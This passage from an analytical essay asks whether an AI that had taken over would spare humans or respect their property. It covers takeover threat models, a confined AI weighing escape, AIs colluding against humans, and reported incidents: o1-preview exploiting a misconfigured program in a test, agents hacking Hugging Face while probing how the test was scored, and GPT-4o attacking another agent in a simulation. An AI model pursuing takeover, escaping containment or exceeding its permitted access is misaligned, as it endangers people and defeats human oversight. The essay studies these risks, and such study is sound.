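Soares also argues that an AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival AI, which could be a serious threat to it even if humans themselves were not. He expects that killing everyone would be easier than making every part of the AI's infrastructure robust against such a rival, and easier than watching people who were trying to evade surveillance.

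Even an AI with modest aims could have this motive. An AI that wanted only one building in which to study prime numbers would still lose it if a rival took over the world.

But killing everyone is a drastic way to stop people from making computers. Bales points out that an AI might need only to keep humans away from a small number of dangerous technologies, much as governments already restrict what private citizens can own. Building a superintelligence takes chip factories, data centres and a lot of electricity, and AIs that already run the economy would control all of these. One commenter under Soares's post argues that several superintelligent police officers for every human would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep the human alive.

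An indifferent AI would choose whichever method took the fewest resources, and guarding people forever might take more than killing them once. The commenter's point matters more for an AI that had some reason to keep humans, because it shows that fear of a rival need not override that reason. The motive also seems likely to weaken over time, since it would be strongest while the AI still depended on factories that humans could sabotage and people still had the chips to build a competitor.

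### Aims that a little would satisfy

The argument so far assumes an AI that always has a use for more resources. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) argues that an AI that might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of doing so has both a lower chance of success and less reason to try, because it can compare the gamble with what it would get by cooperating.

Anna Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman that she described as mostly his, illustrated the choice. An AI confined by its makers has an 80% chance of escaping and taking over the universe, and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. Alternatively, it can stay put and receive a reward. Let *p* be its chance of winning, *q* the chance that humans keep their promise, and *U* the value it places on the reward, on a scale where the whole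 universe is worth 1 and being shut down, or cheated of the reward, is worth 0. It tries to escape if

*p* > *qU*.

The size of the reward needed depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value to the AI. Suppose humans are certain to keep their word. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would refuse any offer below 80% of the universe. If it valued them in proportion to the square root of their amount, it would accept 64%. Salamon considers an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, the AI would prefer a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything. If it could use the whole universe, the 10% chance would be worth a hundred billion times as much to it as the trillionth.

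Salamon suggests that many AIs might be cautious in this sense. She extends this even to an AI that could use vastly more than the universe contains. Such an AI might base its plans entirely on the tiny chance that undiscovered physics would open up further resources. Its ability to run the experiments needed to find out would not grow in proportion to its share of the universe, so it might accept a modest share that was enough to run them. This suggestion is very speculative, but it shows how an AI could want a great deal without being willing to gamble for it.

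More recently, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes making AIs averse to risk, so that humans could pay misaligned ones as little as ten cents a day to cooperate. Humans could build a record of making these payments, and such small sums would do little to help an AI take over.

Bargains of this kind depend on the AI having something to fear. Salamon acknowledges that they fail once an AI's chance of winning exceeds the chance that humans will keep their promise. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and humans are 95% reliable, no reward is large enough. Even a promised reward worth as much as the universe would have an expected value of only 95% of the universe, less than the 99% the AI could expect from fighting. AIs that already control the courts and the armies would be in roughly this position or a stronger one. Caution might make AIs less likely to seize control, but it would give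 humans little to bargain with afterwards.

An easily satisfied goal could still protect people after a takeover, because an AI that had everything it wanted would have no use for their farms. But Bales, crediting Bostrom, notes that an AI might care about tiny increases in the probability of reaching its goal. An AI that needed only a thousand machines, and had them, could keep building spare machines and defences forever, because each one would make failure slightly less likely. To be safe in this respect, an AI would have to settle for a limited amount of what it wants and a good enough chance of getting it.

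Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention the economist Herbert Simon's idea of an agent that accepts any plan above a set standard instead of looking for the best one. They doubt that such an agent would be safe either, because it could meet the standard by building a second AI that pursues the goal without limit.

### Would powerful AIs need to overpower humans?

Bales suggests that an AI might want power over humans either to make them work for it or to stop them from interfering. An AI too weak to control people could do neither, while a very strong one could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from people's anger. Controlling humans therefore makes most sense for an AI between these extremes, in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". AIs might pass through this zone as they improve, or skip it. They might also dominate humans for a time and then lose interest, particularly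 if their aims were narrow.

This is not very comforting when it comes to resources. Bales recognises that an AI could ruin people's lives by using what they need, without giving them orders, and it would not have to be in the Goldilocks zone to do so. As its machines got better at extracting energy and metals, more kinds of land would be worth using.

Narrow aims offer more protection, but Bales thinks they could still leave humans at risk. Many AIs that each took only a little could together strip an area, as locusts do. AIs with limited aims might also agree to seize control and use it for all their goals, if that were the easiest way for each to get what it wanted. He notes that this would require a great deal of power and very good coordination.

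Bales also considers a case in which humans have weapons destructive enough, and secure enough against a first strike, that the risk of retaliation would outweigh the value of Earth's resources. Even a purely selfish AI might then leave humans the planet and take most of the galaxy for itself. But if AIs already controlled the armed forces, humans would no longer have this deterrent.

He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AIs are far more capable than humans, have unlimited aims and pursue power without bound. He regards the existing arguments for those assumptions as speculative. Assuming that AIs control the courts and armies settles much of the question about their capability but leaves their aims open.

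### From useful to pursued

Other philosophers have questioned instrumental convergence itself. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports that Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but does not count the pursuit of power among them. Tarsney himself considers an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning the probability-weighted value of the possible outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's aims, he chooses its values at random. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most aims, but notes that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by how much power they give.

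Whether controlling every farm gives an agent more power than controlling every mine depends on what the agent wants to do. This uncertainty shrinks as an option comes closer to offering absolute power, because an option that let the agent bring about any outcome would be at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent's aim. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is the case that matters most here. His result gives an AI a reason to gain control of the land people live on, but controlling the land does not commit the AI to changing how it is used. A further argument, such as Soares's, is needed to show why the AI would then use the land for something else.

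Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Only an agent with almost no such concerns would accept ruining humanity to gain power.

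This is a good objection to anyone who infers catastrophe from the usefulness of resources alone, but it does not refute Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose third theorem includes the concerns that this inference leaves out. In their terms, Thorstad's reluctance to rob the bank is a Δ*u* larger than the gain from the robbery. He grants that an AI would be dangerous if it gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or if it valued some other goal so much that feasible progress on it outweighed the harm. He objects that nobody has shown that people will build and deploy such an AI.

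The usual argument that a superintelligence would take what humans need to live starts from small failures in AI systems. One system, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned in training to collect keys to open chests, but when keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean much better. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

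The answer shows that the model could recognise an atrocity that its instructions had not explicitly ruled out. This is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because a system can know what people would object to without caring that they object.

### Everything depends on indifference

Soares has repeatedly insisted that he was explaining only why an AI would destroy humanity if it were truly indifferent to it. When commenters objected that an AI might care a little, he replied that this was a separate matter and added a clarification to the post. He accepts that his argument cannot show that AI will probably kill everyone unless AI is also unlikely to care about humans at all. He believes that it is unlikely to care, but he does not try to establish this in the post.

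The argument is persuasive if the AI is completely indifferent to human survival. Such an AI, if it always had a use for more resources and faced no effective resistance, would have no reason to leave people what they need. The remaining uncertainty would mostly be about how soon it acted and whether some remote places were not worth the trouble. But if the AI has any preference about human survival, the smallness of Earth's resources matters. Christiano thinks an AI would gain so little by killing humans that even a tiny preference would decide the matter.

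Exact indifference might also be unusual. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* observes that developers train current AIs first on a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them many human-like concepts, including helpfulness and harmlessness. An AI trained this way may well have some attitude towards humans, but that attitude need not be favourable. Christiano notes that AIs might not like humans very much, or might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, and a slight preference of that kind would make them more dangerous than indifferent ones.

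## What would sparing humans cost, and would a slight preference for it be enough?

An indifferent AI that always had a use for more resources would take what people need even if it gained almost nothing. An AI with a slight preference for human survival would weigh that preference against what it would give up by sparing people. Nobody can calculate that amount precisely, but physics and astronomy give a rough idea of it.

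### Earth's share of the sunlight

Suppose an AI surrounds the sun with collectors but leaves a gap so that light still reaches Earth. By the time sunlight has travelled as far as Earth, it has spread over a sphere whose radius *R* is Earth's distance from the sun. Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc of that light. Its share is

π*r*² / 4π*R*² = (*r* / 2*R*)².

With *r* at 6.4 million metres and *R* at 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky gives the same figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts the sunlight Earth intercepts at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and the sun's total output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Dividing these rounded figures gives 5 parts in ten billion.

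People could live on far less. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies use 800 billion watts, about four millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Producing their food takes much more energy than the food contains. If crops grown under electric lamps turned 1% of the electricity into food energy, feeding everyone would take 80 trillion watts, about one five-trillionth of the sun's output.

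The sun is also only one star. Ord estimates that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, which contain at least 10²¹ stars. Probes limited to a tenth of that speed could still reach a thousandth as much matter. An AI with resources on this scale would lose very little by leaving humans their sunlight.

### What a delay would cost

The larger loss would probably be time. An AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable would have to limit the heat its industry released there and do more of its building in space, which might slow it down at first. Ryan Greenblatt thinks the AI would lose more from this slowdown than from anything else it did to keep people alive. His estimates appear in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

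Soares thought an AI would be in a hurry because galaxies are receding out of its reach. Ord calculates that the region light from Earth could still reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured in units that factor out the universe's expansion, and that this radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the region loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion each year. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. An AI that waited a month would lose about one part in 60 billion, and one that waited a day would lose about one part in two trillion. Losing a billionth of what it could have reached would take about five years.

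Given these figures, the AI would seem to have little reason to hurry. Ord notes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster, so an AI might choose to wait for its own purposes. The calculation relies on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion continues to accelerate.

It is harder to say how long the delay would be. Greenblatt thinks it would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. Christiano also guesses that it would be closer to a month than a year, and thinks that people who expect AI to progress extremely fast should expect a delay of hours or days. Neither shows a detailed calculation, but a simple model explains why faster growth makes humans cheaper to spare. Suppose that protecting Earth leaves the AI's industry *k* times smaller than it would have been, and that the industry then grows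 at the same rate as before, doubling in every period *T*. The AI catches up after

*T* × log₂ *k*.

If industry doubles every month and is eight times smaller than it would have been, the delay is three months and the loss is one part in 20 billion. If it doubles every year and is a thousand times smaller, the delay is ten years and the loss is one part in 500 million. The loss could therefore exceed a billionth if growth were slow, but it would still be tiny.

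### Earth, a shelter or a scan

An AI could spare people without sparing the places where they live. Greenblatt compares three ways of doing this. An upload is a working copy of a person's mind, made by scanning their brain and running the result on a computer.

| What the AI keeps | What could happen to Earth | Cost as a share of the AI's resources |
|---|---|---|
| Earth as a habitable planet | Industry does no catastrophic damage to the environment | Probably under a billionth |
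| Living people in a shelter | The oceans boil and the biosphere is destroyed | Less than preserving Earth |
| People only as uploads | The same | About a trillionth, perhaps less |

By Ord's figures, a trillionth of the reachable universe is what the AI would lose in just under two days of delay.

The size of the AI's preference could therefore determine both whether people survive and how they live. Suppose preserving Earth would take a year's delay, which would lose the AI one part in 5 billion of its resources, and the AI would give up at most one part in 100 billion. It would not preserve Earth, but it might provide a shelter for people. It would take every farm, house and power station, so their owners would lose everything except their lives. A slight preference for human survival does much less to protect property than to prevent extermination.

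Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person would not accept it on reflection, and Soares says that most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them. The difference between uploading people and keeping them alive in their own bodies may not matter much in practice, because Greenblatt has guessed elsewhere that the latter would take at most about a thousand times as many resources once AIs were firmly in control. If so, an AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to sparing humans could do either.

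### Why a tiny preference might be enough

Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. He therefore claims that even a tiny preference for sparing humans would be enough for the AI to spare them.

A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most people and societies would spend far more than that on many things, such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He thinks they would also pay more than that to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about.

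He defines an agent's kindness as the share of its resources that it would use to help weaker creatures get what they want. He believes that humans would use well over a millionth of theirs. To expect an AI to refuse to give up even a trillionth, someone must believe that AIs will be a million times less kind than humans. It would be strange to feel confident of that, because humans are the only example we have of highly intelligent minds.

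His other argument is that preferences form messily. Human preferences vary between people and conflict within one person. If an AI's preferences are equally mixed, at least a few may favour humans. For example, an AI with 100 independent preferences, each with a 1% chance of favouring weaker creatures, has a 63% chance of having at least one that does. Training would hardly penalise such a small amount of kindness, because the AI would give up so little for it. Developers also train AIs to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and reward the AIs for behaving in ways people like.

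But the same arithmetic applies to preferences that are bad for humans. If each of the 100 also had a 1% chance of favouring something incompatible with human life, the AI would be just as likely to have a preference like that. Christiano recognises this and still regards an AI takeover as a serious danger to billions of people.

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness is a poor guide to AIs. Christiano understands him to argue that humans became kind through a series of accidents that AIs will not share: people needed to trade favours, lived mostly among allies, understood others by imagining themselves in their place, and inherited certain religious ideas. Christiano replies that having many separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke. Other minds would lack some of these causes but might have others, including some that humans lack.

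Christiano and Yudkowsky are both generalising from one species, and neither has shown whether the causes at work in AI training produce kindness. Yudkowsky needs to be more confident than Christiano does, because he has to rule out even very weak preferences for sparing humans.

### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky wrote his essay about sunlight to answer people who say AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire. If Arnault has $170 billion, $77 is the same share of his wealth as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the sun's output. He could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Even if he gave $77 each to randomly chosen causes, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that.

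The comparison refutes the argument from size but not Christiano's argument, because Christiano assumes that the AI has some preference about humans and asks how strong it must be for the AI to spare them. Yudkowsky says that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, and that whether he wants one is almost the whole question. He and Christiano therefore disagree about what AIs will want.

He adds that if engineers could make an AI care about humans, the solar system would not need to be large, because all human bodies together use only a small fraction as much power as Earth receives in sunlight. He understates how much size helps. An AI that had only Earth's sunlight would need about four parts in ten thousand of it to grow everyone's food under lamps. If the AI had the sun's whole output, that share would fall to one part in five trillion. A large universe can't make an AI care about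 humans, but an AI with that much more energy could care much less about them and still spare them.

Arnault is also deciding whether to give something, whereas the AI is deciding whether to take something that people need to live. Many people who would ignore a letter asking for $77 would be horrified by the idea of killing the sender for $77. Most humans distinguish sharply between failing to help someone and killing them. An AI might not, but the comparison with Arnault is no evidence of that.

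### Humans, or something like them

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he doubts that this would save actual humans. People who decided to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and might change the animals and their habitats so much that little of the original was left. An AI that liked having humans around might similarly replace them with humanlike beings that suited it better. One critic of Greenblatt imagines crude simulated people who praise the AI all day.

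Even an AI that liked humans could choose a facsimile of them instead. If it liked the facsimile slightly more, it would get more satisfaction by spending the same resources on that. Soares also imagines an AI that devotes a trillionth of its resources to granting people's wishes exactly as stated. In that case, only the most careful people might avoid destroying themselves with their wishes.

Christiano replies that people who care about cows care at least a little about what the actual cows want, not just about pleasing cow-shaped objects. If a creature hates the help it is offered, a kind person tries something else. He grants that some utilitarians might "help" humans in a way most humans would consider as bad as murder, but thinks most people would ask first. An AI that wasn't sure what was good for people could leave them alone.

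After this exchange, Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that an AI might keep existing humans and warp them to suit itself instead of killing them. That would be terrible, but different from extermination. He still thought an AI was unlikely to care about humans in the particular way that would let them live as they wished.

The treatment of farm animals is not a very reassuring example, since humans devote far more resources to producing meat, milk and eggs than to the animals' welfare. Christiano answers that people kill cows for a significant gain, not for trivial reasons. Machines that did all the useful work would gain much less from using humans this way. But an AI might have plans for the Earth itself, such as making it more beautiful or restoring its wildlife. Even if it were willing to devote only a billionth of its resources to such plans, that could be enough for it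 to remove people from their homes. Greenblatt responds that the AI could still keep them alive somewhere else using few resources.

### Caring a little without paying a little

Another objection is that an AI could sincerely prefer a world with humans in it and still decide not to give up the resources that world would require. Someone who likes peaches much more than apples may buy only peaches, rather than spending a small share of his fruit budget on apples.

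Whether a slight preference leads to slight spending depends on how the AI values its other resources. Let *N* be the number of galaxies it could reach and *c* the share of them that sparing humans would cost. Suppose the AI values every galaxy equally and values human survival as much as *h* galaxies. It spares humans only if

*h* > *cN*.

If sparing humans would delay the AI by a month, *cN* is about a quarter of a galaxy, which is at least ten billion stars on Ord's figures. An AI that valued humanity only as much as a million stars would then kill everyone. A larger universe doesn't make sparing humans more likely in this case, because *cN* grows with *N*.

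Now suppose the AI's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Losing a small share *c* of its resources then lowers its satisfaction by about *c* units, however many galaxies it has. It would accept a month's delay to spare humans if their survival were worth more than about 0.00000000002 units to it. An AI might behave similarly if its decisions came from a bargain among many internal drives, each controlling a share of its resources.

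Greenblatt replies that by a small motivation he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, whatever the total. He agrees that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour the humans already using some of it. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has aims of that kind. But Greenblatt thinks that people often care about more than that, and that even fairly utilitarian people would probably refuse to kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

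His reply implies that the kind of preference matters as much as its strength. A rule against killing existing people could protect humans even if the AI didn't much like them, while a mild fondness for worlds containing humans might not. Developers train current AIs to refuse to harm people, which is closer to a rule. But the AI might abandon such a rule if it examined its values and decided that existing people deserved no priority over the much larger number of other minds it could create.

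An AI with a slight preference for sparing humans might also neglect to act on it. Greenblatt notes that humans and their organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work. For example, a government that would gladly spend $100 to save a rare snail may never hear about the snail. Greenblatt considers it plausible but unlikely that a superintelligence would fail in this way. Such neglect does seem less likely with humans than with snails, because humans can talk and built the AI.

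### Impatience and races between AIs

The low estimates assume that the AI cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. If it instead valued things 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it nearly 1% of all the value it could get, around 500 million times as much as the loss of galaxies. Even if it discounted the future by only about 0.001% per year, it would lose almost a millionth. A preference for sparing humans worth a billionth would then be far too weak to outweigh the loss.

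Greenblatt observes that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI more willing to accept a deal from humans and less interested in taking over, since it would care little about rewards that arrive late. Like aversion to risk, impatience would help humans mainly before AIs controlled the courts and the armies.

Competition between AIs could make sparing humans an even greater sacrifice. Suppose two AIs each control half of all industry, and industry doubles every month. If one pauses for a month to protect Earth while the other keeps growing, its share falls from half to a third, and it might also lose a war. A single dominant AI would lose only one part in 60 billion from the same delay. A few days' head start can be very valuable to one AI, even though AIs as a whole gain almost nothing from it. Christiano considers this kind of conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity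 to die after a takeover.

The two AIs could avoid this by agreeing to wait, which would leave their shares unchanged. Superintelligent AIs might be good at making such agreements and checking that others keep them. But competition could eliminate slight preferences before any agreement protected them. Soares doubts there would be long fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. But he also thinks the winner would be unlikely to have a useful preference about humans.

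In a society of AIs, a single AI with no preference for sparing humans could make Earth uninhabitable for all of them. If ten AIs each had an independent 90% chance of caring enough about humans, the chance that all ten did would be only about 35%. Their values would probably not be independent if developers had trained them in similar ways. The AIs that did care could also try to restrain the others, but how many resources this took would depend on how strong the others were.

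A slight preference would also do little to stop an AI that had an important reason to kill. Greenblatt thinks it would not prevent many of the deaths in a violent takeover, or save people from an AI that wanted them dead. Once AIs run the armies, the fighting may be over, but an AI could still be hostile.

### What current models prefer and what they do

Researchers have begun to measure the preferences of existing language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 possible outcomes and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Examples of such outcomes are receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first, and then fitted a formula to the answers. In this formula, the value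 of each outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

where Φ turns the difference into a probability using the bell curve. If the formula fits well, the model's answers are consistent enough to describe as a single ranking.

Larger models gave more decisive and consistent answers. In the largest, the chance of finding a circular preference, such as *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, was below 1%. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Mazeika and colleagues also found cases in which models valued themselves above humans.

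These results give Christiano some support, since the larger models were rarely indifferent between outcomes. They also show that training can produce preferences about human lives that the developers presumably never intended. But a model gives up nothing by choosing between two sentences, and a model that ranks lives on a questionnaire may not act on that ranking.

An experiment in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) comes closer to testing behaviour. Two agents run by language models shared a simulated world in which energy was running out, and each could attack the other to take its energy or share its own. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of runs with the default instructions, but in only 16.7% when the instructions presented the situation as a game. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked under either set of instructions, but they rarely shared. With the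 default instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 shared in 16.7% of runs and GPT-4.1 in none.

All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from only six runs, and 83.3% would mean five attacks. The victims were other AI agents, not people. Still, models from the same company differed greatly, which suggests that readiness to take another's resources is not a fixed feature of language models. The effect of the game wording suggests that this readiness depends heavily on how the models understand the situation.

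Studies like these are cheap to run and often use small models. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) examines how 11 models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, choose between their own survival and harm to humans. Its 570 simulations, each 13 rounds long, cost less than $30 in total. All 11 models are far behind the best systems of 2026.

Incidents outside such simulations involve more capable systems. Yudkowsky describes a security test of o1-preview, an OpenAI model, in which the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control program on the network and used it to start a new copy of the target that output the answer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month that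 the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that AI agents can violate a real company's property rights while pursuing a task, without any apparent hostility towards the company. It is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would let people die, because the agents were working on a particular task and set of instructions, and nobody's life depended on what they did.

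Neither the experiments nor the incidents test Christiano's argument directly. GPT-4o attacked another agent when its own energy was critically low, so it might not have survived if it had spared the other. Christiano's claim is about an AI that could spare people while giving up almost nothing. A better test would offer a model a very small advantage for destroying something people needed, and measure how small the advantage had to be before the model refused. Even a model that refused might change with further training. Christiano accepts that if developers trained an AI for long enough on tasks where kindness was a significant disadvantage, it would eventually stop being kind.

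## Would AIs that need law among themselves uphold human property?

An AI that didn't care about humans might still leave their property alone if robbing them put its own property at risk. In a society of AIs, each AI would own things that others could take, so the AIs would presumably want a law against theft. If that law covered everyone, it would protect humans even if they couldn't help enforce it.

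Hanson's comparison between living among robots and choosing a country to retire in was an early form of this argument. He returned to it in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had written that humans could not expect to survive in the long run if a powerful AI valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence. Hanson thought this put too much weight on values. In his view, societies have greatly reduced war and theft over the last few centuries mainly by getting better at making commitments and monitoring one another, which takes little empathy. With secure property rights, he thought, people with modest savings could support many descendants, even if robots outbid them for the best sea views.

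Hanson acknowledged that war and theft still happen and that the trend might not continue. His optimism depends on robots using the same law with humans as they use among themselves, and he said little about why they would.

### Law as a standing majority

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, at first doubted Hanson's claim and later partly agreed with it. She first considered a single AI deciding whether to rob one person. The AI gains from the robbery if the property, minus whatever the AI loses in taking it, is worth more than anything the person would produce with it. This will usually be true once machines do all useful work better than people. But Grace pointed out that this calculation leaves out everyone except that AI and that person.

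Without law, the strongest coalition takes whatever it wants until a stronger one forms. Grace describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim in any smaller conflict, so that anyone strong enough to rob a neighbour has to face a much stronger group. The group needs to hold most of the power, whatever its share of the population. Humans could therefore be safe without any power of their own, as long as the AIs that upheld the law were stronger than any group that wanted to break it.

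Grace gave two reasons why it would be hard for the AIs to agree to rob humans together, neither of which depends on human nature. First, a conspirator has to win over a majority before anyone reports the plot, and those it approaches risk punishment just for keeping quiet. Second, a successful robbery makes the next one easier, because everyone finds it easier to believe that others will join in, and an AI in the majority this time could be in the minority next time.

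Suppose robbing humans would make each participating AI 1% richer, and a failed attempt would cost each conspirator half its wealth. Even ignoring the danger of later robberies, joining would raise an AI's expected wealth only if the attempt were more than 98% likely to succeed. As long as most AIs expect the others to uphold the law, none of them has much reason to break it.

Law in this sense is a focal point, an outcome that people or AIs settle on because each expects the others to do the same. A focal point can collapse when those expectations change. If every AI became 99% sure that the others would join a raid on human property, each would gain by joining, and the raid would succeed because everyone expected it to.

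Grace could not tell how much of the stability of human law comes from these general features and how much from compassion. Most people would not rob the elderly even if they were certain to get away with it, so the safety of the elderly is weak evidence about what law can do without compassion. She suggested looking at people many others would happily rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thought they often fare badly but usually much better than they would without law. She had not studied the question extensively.

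### Standing aside while a ruler robs someone else

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models a similar problem between a ruler and his subjects. The ruler can rob either of two groups, A and B, and he loses power only if both challenge him. Challenging him harms the group that does it, and neither group wants to do it alone. If each group expects the other to resist any violation, the ruler respects everyone's rights out of self-interest. Otherwise he can rob B while A stands aside, especially if he gives A some of the proceeds.

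For example, suppose each group has an income of 8 a year, and the ruler takes 6 from B and gives 2 of it to A. A ends the year with 10 if it stands aside, or 7 if it helps B overthrow the ruler at a cost of 1. Standing aside is better if A considers only this year. But suppose that once the groups have failed to help each other, the ruler picks a victim at random every year. Each group then has 10 in good years and 2 in bad ones, an average of 6, instead of the 8 it would have if they defended each other. By resisting, A gives up 3 this year and gains an average of 2 in every later year. This is worthwhile if A values each year's income at least 60% as much as the previous year's.

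Humans would fit poorly into this game. A defends B because it will need B's help later, and humans who could not enforce their own claims could not help anyone else. An AI would benefit from defending humans only if other AIs drew conclusions from what it did. They might be more willing to defend an AI that had defended humans, or suspect that an AI that had failed to defend humans would not defend them either.

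Other research on constitutions that survive without an outside enforcer is not very encouraging for humans. According to *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, such a constitution must advance the interests of the "politically important groups" among the citizens, and humans would not be such a group in this scenario. In *Constitution or Conflict?*, Grossman (2002) finds that groups can more easily settle a dispute through a constitution instead of fighting if no party has a big advantage in a conflict, the losses from fighting would be large compared with what is at stake, and the parties care almost as much about the future as the present. AIs of similar strength could meet all these conditions in disputes with one another, but they would have an overwhelming advantage in a dispute with humans.

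Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, offer somewhat more hope. They explain how a community could maintain law without a central authority if its members punished offenders themselves, by refusing to deal with them or damaging their reputations. The members would need a shared standard of what deserves punishment, and the model predicts that the institution announcing it must have qualities such as stability, openness, universality and clarity. A rule protecting every owner would be universal and clear, which favours including humans. But a rule against robbing AIs would be just as clear, and it would cover everyone whose help the AIs needed to punish offenders.

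### What an AI would gain by joining in

The most detailed version of the argument is Guive Assadi's post *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He asks why the other 49 states don't seize everything in Alaska, which he values at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because Americans care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. A trillion dollars is about 3% of what the American economy produces in a year, so a fairly mild recession would cancel the gain.

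A federation also faces this danger from its own government. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) ask what prevents a national government from overwhelming the member states, and argue that the rules survive only if officials at every level have an incentive to keep them.

Assadi makes the same argument about humans who own property but do no work. If AIs robbed them, every AI would wonder whether it might be next, and AIs would work and invest less. He cites the collapse of Russian production after the Bolsheviks seized industry and grain. His argument depends on AIs owning property too, since an AI that owned nothing would have no reason to fear being robbed.

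A short calculation shows how afraid an AI would have to be. Let *h* be the share of all wealth that humans own, and *q* the amount by which robbing them raises an AI's own risk of later losing everything. If the AIs divide the proceeds in proportion to what they already own, each AI's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). If an AI values wealth in proportion to its amount and was otherwise safe, it comes out ahead on average only if

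(1 − *q*) / (1 − *h*) > 1,

which simplifies to *h* > *q*. If humans own 1% of all wealth, the robbery makes each AI about 1% richer, and a rise of one percentage point in its own risk of total loss cancels the gain. The robbery could also slow the economy by making AIs distrust each other. The last column of the table gives the delay that would cancel the gain if the economy doubled every year.

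| Share of wealth that humans own | Gain to each AI | Added risk of total loss that cancels it | Delay that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900% | 90 percentage points | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 100% | 50 points | 1 year |
| 10% | 11% | 10 points | 8 weeks |
| 1% | 1% | 1 point | 5 days |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01 points | 76 minutes |

A smaller added risk would deter cautious AIs. If humans owned 1%, an AI that valued wealth in proportion to its square root would refuse to join at an added risk of half a percentage point. But an AI that expected to lose only half its wealth in any later robbery would tolerate twice the added risk shown in the table.

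The argument is therefore much stronger if humans own little. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property, because they will earn higher wages than humans and invest them. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a case where AIs pretend that humans control almost everything on Earth, and predict that all the AIs would strongly prefer to stop pretending. If humans owned 90% of everything, the AIs could each become ten times richer by robbing them, and only an enormous fear of setting a precedent would stop them. The most dangerous time for humans might be soon after AIs took over the courts and armies, while humans still held title to most of the capital.

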